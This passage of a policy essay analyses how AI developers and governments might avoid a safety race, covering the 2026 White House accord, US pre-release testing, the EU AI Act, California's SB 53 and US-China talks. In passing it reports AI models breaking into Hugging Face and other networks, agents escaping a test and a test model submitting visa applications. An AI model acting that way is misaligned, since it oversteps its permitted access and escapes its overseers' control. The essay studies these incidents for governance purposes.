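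INPO's success is harder to measure than Responsible Care's failure. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the Commission tightened its own rules at the same time. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied the sale or transfer of about half of American reactors from utilities with regulated prices to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Safety at these reactors did not get worse relative to reactors that didn't change hands, and it improved by some measures. Competition apparently did no harm to safety in an industry with high minimum standards, though the study can't show how much INPO contributed to those standards.

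#### How far AI resembles either industry

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, politicians and customers had reason to worry about every company with similar models.

But when INPO began, most nuclear operators were local monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers, so its c was already low before INPO did anything. Reactors also change slowly, so inspectors can expect what they learn about well-run plants to stay useful. A frontier developer can replace its best model within months, and its inspectors are still working out what to look for.

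In these respects the AI industry is closer to the chemical industry, where companies compete for the same customers and outsiders can't easily see how careful each one is. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 could therefore turn out like Responsible Care. It would be more like INPO if it inspected members itself and reported serious failures to an agency that could block a release.

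### What governments required in December 2026

No government agency has that kind of relationship with AI developers yet. Governments have instead produced pledges, unpublished procedures, disclosure laws and, in Europe, one set of binding duties.

| Measure | Who checks | Sanction | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | None specified | Six companies that signed |
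| US pre-release access | A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency | None officially, but the government has used export controls | Developers that agree to take part, excluding open models |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or removal from the EU market | Any developer that puts a powerful enough model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, relying mainly on what developers report | Up to $1 million per violation | Large developers of the most powerful models |
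| Anthropic's published proposal | A government agency, or private evaluators that it authorizes | The government could block or reverse a release | Nobody unless Congress passes it |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", ranging from controls inside each company to outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

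President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as only a start, while David Sacks treated it as a sign that the companies had accepted responsibility.

The White House got the companies to commit to deadlines for safety measures, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company promised that by December 31 it would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

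In 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord improves on them by setting dates, so outsiders at least know when to ask each company who its auditor is.

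But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The standards due in January are internal, so there could be six different ones. A company that expects its rivals to choose easy standards has little reason to choose a hard one for itself.

The internal teams may not make much difference either. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, but they lacked the authority to stop the work. An internal team deters a company from cutting corners only if executives have to listen to it or if it can report its findings outside the company.

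Outside auditors would be more independent, but each company chooses and pays its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the accord a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the history of American accounting supports her concern to some extent. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but the AI accord has no equivalent.

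The government's role is growing slowly. The task force behind the accord adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The task force also plans a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it isn't clear what its leaders would do to a company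 that ignored them.

A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The commission could act against a company that advertised an audit it never had, but a company that hired a weak auditor and then ignored the findings would have kept its promise.

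For now, the accord mostly provides assurance. If the companies are in a stag hunt, shared dates may help each one believe the others will act. But under the starting payoffs, a company does better by doing as little as it can while its rivals take the accord seriously.

### Early access to models

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. President Trump went further in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A developer loses little by waiting 30 days if its closest rivals wait too.

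The order describes the framework as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the framework has the structure of a workable system but would have to be mandatory to work. But the president could not simply have made it mandatory. An article in Just Security argues that a permit system would need a basis in existing law or new legislation from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one without it.

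Some critics think the United States already has a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit sales of technology abroad, to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until July 1. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed two weeks after the ban that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organizations. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result de facto licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

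The government can stop a release. A developer could challenge an order in court, but a lead in AI may last only six months, so the developer could lose its lead even if it won the case. But both events happened before the government finished the framework in early August, so they are better evidence of what officials can do without a framework than of how officials use this one.

This kind of power has a serious flaw as a way to solve a collective action problem, because governments can use it arbitrarily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold, and a single jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted it. The government's already poor relationship with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it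 might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

A penalty encourages care only if careful developers can expect to avoid it. Suppose the government is equally likely to withdraw a careful developer's model and a careless one's, lowering either developer's payoff by an average of 4 points. Then a, b, c and d all fall by 4, and the advantage of defecting over cooperating stays the same. If developers think that officials punish companies they dislike, they will put their effort into staying friendly with officials.

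The administration makes this worse by not publishing the framework. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to it, and a nonprofit is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government may have good reason to hide the details of a test for dangerous cyber abilities, since attackers could learn from them. But it could publish what triggers a review, and whether a model has passed, without revealing the test. Rivals would then also know more about one another.

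The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to writing new rules for them.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting minimum requirements for the whole industry. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about three days. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to developers of open-weight models above the threshold.

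The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers that break them. The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales, or less than two days if the company's revenue has since grown eightfold, the industry's annual rate in 2026 by Todd's estimate. A developer that expected to gain several months' lead by skipping its evaluations could decide that the lead was worth the fine.

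The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market is a stronger deterrent, because developers of more successful models have more to lose. Using that power would carry some political risk, since European companies and voters may already depend on a successful model.

The Act may also not cover systems that a company uses only for its own research, because its duties mainly concern models that developers put on the EU market. This gap is serious if developers use their strongest unreleased models to build the next ones.

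### State laws and proposals in Congress

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of some risks from internal use. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar transparency laws in New York and Illinois.

The penalties are tiny compared with the companies' valuations. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than a millionth of that. Laws like this are more useful for the evidence they produce than for their fines. If a company has to publish what it promises to do, its rivals, its employees and people who sue it can compare its conduct with the promise.

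Some of those lawsuits have begun. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defense. Anthropic warned investors that it might also face "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Anthropic's proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report incidents promptly.

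Of all the measures here, this one would change the payoffs most. It would apply to every American developer above the threshold, and a blocked release can cost far more than a fine. But its effect would depend heavily on the details. On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

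Under that standard, officials would lose many cases in which a model was dangerous but nobody could say when it would do harm. If they blocked only one careless release in five, a developer with c at 40 could still expect more than 31 points from exploiting a careful rival. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

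Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles a House task force had proposed.

### Whether regulators know enough

Regulators who can't measure a risk will sometimes punish the wrong company. In the example with a fine of 8 points and a 50% chance of detection, suppose officials also fine careful developers 20% of the time by mistake. This lowers a to 8.4 and b to −5.6, and raises the trust threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Fines encourage care only to the extent that careless developers are more likely to be fined than careful ones, and here the difference is 30 percentage points.

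Askell and colleagues warn that bad regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. Amodei says Anthropic held back from supporting stricter rules in 2023 and 2024 because of a similar concern that lawmakers might have required a lot of paperwork while missing the real dangers. He also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't tell what a technology will do until it has become hard to control. Waiting for better knowledge therefore carries its own risk, which is greater for a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

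Regulators can catch some kinds of carelessness, such as breaking a specific promise to run a test, without knowing everything about a model. If they caught 60% of companies that broke such a promise and wrongly accused only 5% of those that kept it, a fine of 8 points would lower the threshold to 0.4. But a company can follow every procedure and still release something dangerous.

Governments can also draw on private expertise. Under the "regulatory markets" approach, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark outlined in 2019, the government sets goals and authorizes private organizations to write and enforce the detailed rules. Anthropic's proposal allows for this as an alternative to a government agency. Private evaluators could update their tests without waiting for a new law. But they would be tempted to be lenient with the companies that choose them, so the government would still need some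 expertise of its own to inspect them.

### Capture and political control

Regulators can come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This danger is greater with AI than in most industries, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies can also offer officials well-paid jobs and draft the bills that Congress considers. The process can go wrong even if a company sincerely wants regulation. For example, the leaked draft that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in private seems to have given the government much less power than the company's public proposal suggested.

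The opposite danger is that officials use safety rules for their own purposes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that prefers voluntary testing, warns that a regulatory choke point, however well designed, "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since aviation regulators have long had the power to ground aircraft without routinely using it against companies that a president dislikes. But the ban on Claude Fable 5 shows that the danger is real, even without a licensing law. A government that lacks the proper legal power to stop a dangerous model may stretch a power that was not meant for that purpose.

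A statute could reduce the risks of favoritism and retaliation. Anthropic's published proposal would let officials block models only over four named risks and would include protections against political favoritism. If officials also had to publish their reasons and defend them in court, it would be harder for companies to win quiet favors and for officials to punish critics. Because court review takes time, a law would probably have to let officials briefly halt a release before a court rules.

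### Whether developers would leave

Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies could easily relocate to avoid strict national rules, which might lead countries to compete by offering looser ones. They also cited research by Genschel and Plümper showing that such competition sometimes raises standards instead.

Relocating does little to help a developer escape a rule that applies to sales. The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. Suppose that following the rules lowers a developer's payoff by 1 point and access to European customers raises it by 3. The developer does better by complying than by leaving the European market, wherever its offices are. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe.

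Frontier developers would also find it harder to relocate now than in 2019. They depend on huge data centers and on researchers who may not want to emigrate. The advanced chips they need are subject to American export controls, so the United States would keep some influence over a company that left. A developer is more likely to keep its headquarters where they are and delay a product in the stricter market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its new models from Europe. Such a delay deprives customers in that market of the product without slowing the race among developers.

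Strict rules could shift business to foreign developers. Stratfor says the American restrictions of June 2026 threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A 30-day review is short compared with the lead of several months that American models have over the best Chinese ones. An open-ended ban would help Chinese companies much more, especially if customers abroad concluded that Washington could cut off an American model overnight.

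## Developers and countries outside the agreement

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down, their agreement wouldn't bind Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or anyone else who hadn't signed it. An outsider could take customers from the members while they held back, and could also build the dangerous system they were trying to postpone.

Losing customers makes members less willing to cooperate. If a careless outsider releases its products sooner and so takes business only from careful members, a and b both fall, just as they do when careful testing costs more. In the running example with a trust threshold of 0.75, a loss of 2 points is enough to make cooperation irrational at any realistic level of trust.

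### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the outsiders are three months behind and keep going at full speed while the members slow to half speed. Each month the outsiders make a month's progress and the members make half a month's, so the outsiders draw level in six months. In general, the time they need is

t = L / (u − m)

Here L is the members' lead, in months of progress at full speed, and u and m are the speeds of the outsiders and the members, where 1 is full speed. If the outsiders continue at full speed and the members stop completely, a three-month lead lasts three months. If the members slow by only a fifth, it lasts 15 months.

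A short lead also limits how long a slowdown can delay dangerous capabilities, because the members can't delay them by more than their lead while outsiders continue at full speed. Suppose that at full speed the members would reach a dangerous level of capability in six months and the outsiders in nine. If the members slow to half speed, they need 12 months, but the outsiders still get there in nine. The slowdown delays the danger by three months, and stopping altogether wouldn't delay it any further.

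The outsiders may not manage full speed, however, because followers progress partly by copying, and members who slow down leave them less to copy. Followers train on the outputs of stronger models, read published research and see which of the leader's ideas worked. Goldstein and Salib point out that matching the best model is cheap six months later, which suggests that copying saves a lot. If the outsiders' speed fell to 75%, they would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. Overtaking might be harder still, since they would then have nobody to follow.

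Members can also speed up again once their lead is gone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, analyzes a pacing strategy in which the firm that is behind always races, and the two firms hold back together only after it has caught up. An outsider that is racing now might therefore be willing to slow down later, but the members may not find out until they have lost their lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

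### How far behind the outsiders are

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. With that lead, the members could go at half speed for 12 to 14 months before open-weight models caught up.

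Single tests can give a very different picture. A Chinese survey of AI, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, the same field in which Epoch AI found a lag of half a year. The survey also reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came fourth of 189 models in an overall ranking but first in a test of building web pages.

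A model can do well on one test because its developer focused on that skill, so a measure that combines many tests is a better guide to the overall lag. But an agreement about hacking abilities should depend on the lag in hacking. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. If American companies have much stronger models in-house than their Chinese rivals do, the true lead is longer than three months.

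The gap between American and Chinese developers is far wider in computing power than in performance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis that Anthropic cites expected Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says the performance gap is narrow partly because Chinese companies use smuggled chips and access American computing power through data centers abroad. If that is right, closing those routes would slow Chinese developers, though less so if they are close mainly because they use their chips well.

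#### Open-weight developers

According to the Chinese survey, the leading Chinese open-weight models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models, sometimes less than a tenth. Meta is partly an open-weight developer too, since it released an open-weight version of its strongest model in August.

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Each release also helps other developers that are behind catch up. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the frontier, anyone with enough hardware to run it can start from there, including companies and governments that could never have trained it. An agreement that covered training but not the release of weights would not prevent this.

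A developer outside the agreement is easier to monitor in one respect if it releases open weights, because anyone can test the models without asking permission. Members can therefore estimate the capabilities of its released models fairly well, though not what it is training next.

### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would gain. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed Trump's pushback among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous"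 Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

If only American companies slow down, their lead shrinks, but that doesn't show how much the lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means. A country could lead in some capabilities and not others, or lead for only a few months. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also affect military power. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

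If a lead is worth as much as the administration thinks, China has just as much reason to race as the United States, and if it is worth less, the American c is lower and restraint is easier.

#### Using a lead to slow down

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. Amodei says that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may leave it to authoritarian powers. He wants to keep the American lead and use it to gain time for safety work.

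In this view, export controls on chips are part of a safety policy. A three-month lead allows six months of work at half speed before outsiders catch up, and a 12-month lead allows two years. Controls might both lengthen the lead and slow the outsiders. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that American export controls help defend it. In Senate testimony on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

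Anthropic would also profit from controls that held back its competitors, though it has given up some business by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies. A stronger objection is that, although a longer lead would let American companies slow down, they could use the extra months to race one another instead.

On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip that Chinese buyers can get a license for, but they have ordered few while China tries to develop its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose its lead and its ability to offer chips in exchange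 for restraint.

Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. On the day of the new restrictions, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which argues that unilateral export controls have eroded trust between the major powers and that this has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Asia Times reported that even before the September summit, Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further. A country has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects its rival to use the slowdown to lock in a lead.

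### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start talks on AI between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as a way to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

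The channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face breach. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The US government might also have nothing to report at first, since OpenAI needed nearly a week to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own models.

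The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump said they would create "some joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting.

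None of these agreements slows AI development. They are closer to small first steps that rivals can take to build trust, because neither side loses much if the other breaks its word.

### Whether both sides fear losing control

A US-China agreement to limit AI would be more feasible if both governments feared the same disaster. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, wants them to set shared limits on two dangers, loss of control and malicious use. In a Chinese interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), he proposes that they begin by monitoring and responding to incidents, then bring in more countries. He also points out that the two countries already depend on each other, since American chips are important in China and Chinese models are popular around the world.

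The *Qiushi* essay is the best recent evidence of such a fear in China. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs quotes, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

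The essay calls for innovation and risk control to advance together. This sounds like Amodei's pacing, but the essay proposes to do it by speeding up work on safety testing and emergency response, not by slowing down. It also recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

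Two months earlier, Chinese officials had dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, said Beijing was more immediately worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear might regulate what chatbots say and still want research to go faster. Chinese companies don't seem eager to slow down either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

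The two governments' fears overlap enough for agreements on incidents and misuse. A joint slowdown would require each government to believe that the other feared losing control more than coming second, and the public evidence for that is weak on both sides.

### Threatening a rival's data centers

Countries that don't trust each other might still avoid an AI race if racing could provoke an attack. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites work by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) on how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

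Suppose each country gets a = 10 points from mutual restraint, c = 40 from a lead gained in secret, and d = 2 if both race. If a country would respond to a secret advance only by racing too, it needs at least a 79% chance of noticing in time to deter one. If it would instead disable the other country's project, leaving the racer with −10 points, the racer expects 40(1 − x) − 10x, where x is the chance that its rival notices. This is no better than the 10 points from mutual restraint if x is at least 60%. The threat therefore allows for somewhat weaker monitoring, but the countries still need to monitor each other.

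The threat of attack also has to be credible. If the racer thinks a rival that notices would have only a 50% chance of attacking and would otherwise just race, x must be at least 68%. A government might well hesitate to bomb a data center in a country with nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be less dangerous, but it might delay the project by only a few weeks.

A government that disabled a rival's AI project would have to act before the harm occurred, on uncertain evidence about what the rival was training, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. The government could mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and start a war. Each side would also have a reason to hide its projects, spread them across many sites or put them underground. That would make it harder for the two sides to observe each other, which pacing depends on. And since a large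 data center may also run software for hospitals and banks, disabling it could harm many people uninvolved in the race.

### What an agreement would have to count

ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The difficulty rises partly because inspectors would need to see more.

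| Agreement | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|
| Ban on help with biological weapons | How each country's models respond to dangerous requests |
| Testing before release | Every powerful model, before the public gets it |
| Limit on new data centers | Sites, electricity use and chips |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Unreleased models, training runs and how researchers use AI |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Military command systems |

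Amodei compares a speed limit on AI development to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That seems right for the leader, but a country that is behind gains less from an equal slowdown, so China has less reason to agree.

The most detailed proposal for inspections here is in a blog post, Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. The proposal would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each country could build, and it borrows three methods from nuclear non-proliferation. Countries would declare their large data centers, which satellites can spot from their size and heat. Inspectors would keep accounts of advanced chips, which come from only a few suppliers. They would also visit declared sites, sometimes at short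 notice.

This would be easier to check than a limit on research, but it might miss a lot. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 20,000 chips would need only 30 megawatts, or 3% of a gigawatt. At the speed assumed earlier, it would still pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. Chip accounts could reveal these smaller sites, but only if they covered smuggled chips, chips that companies rent abroad and chips made in China.

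The proposal also assumes that AI can't improve itself much without a huge increase in computing power, which is hard to reconcile with METR's view that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. A cap on new data centers would leave existing ones running, and companies could keep finding better ways to use them. The cap would probably slow progress, but by less than one would expect from the number of canceled data centers.

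#### Civilian and military uses

Generality makes all of this harder. A missile has no civilian use, so a treaty can limit the number of missiles. Nuclear inspectors have a more difficult job, but they can measure how enriched uranium is. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. No similar measurement separates a civilian AI chip from a military one. The same chips can train a model to find new drugs or to plan air strikes, and one model may be able to do both.

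Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell civilian from military uses of AI would see commercial and military secrets. Each government might also suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Checking only the number of chips and their electricity use would protect secrets better, but limits based on those checks would restrict hospitals and weapons programs alike.

Generality also weakens the kind of bargain that helped persuade countries to give up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries that renounced these weapons help with civilian nuclear power. The United States could similarly offer China medical or scientific AI in exchange for a slowdown, but if it provided a general-purpose model, that model could also improve China's military and speed up its AI research.

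Some critics object to leaving these choices to the leading powers. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for the United Nations General Assembly to start a process on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A broader international body would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. Broad membership would help with open-weight models, which people can run almost anywhere. But negotiations among nearly 200 countries could take years, and they would achieve little without the United States and China, which build the most capable systems.
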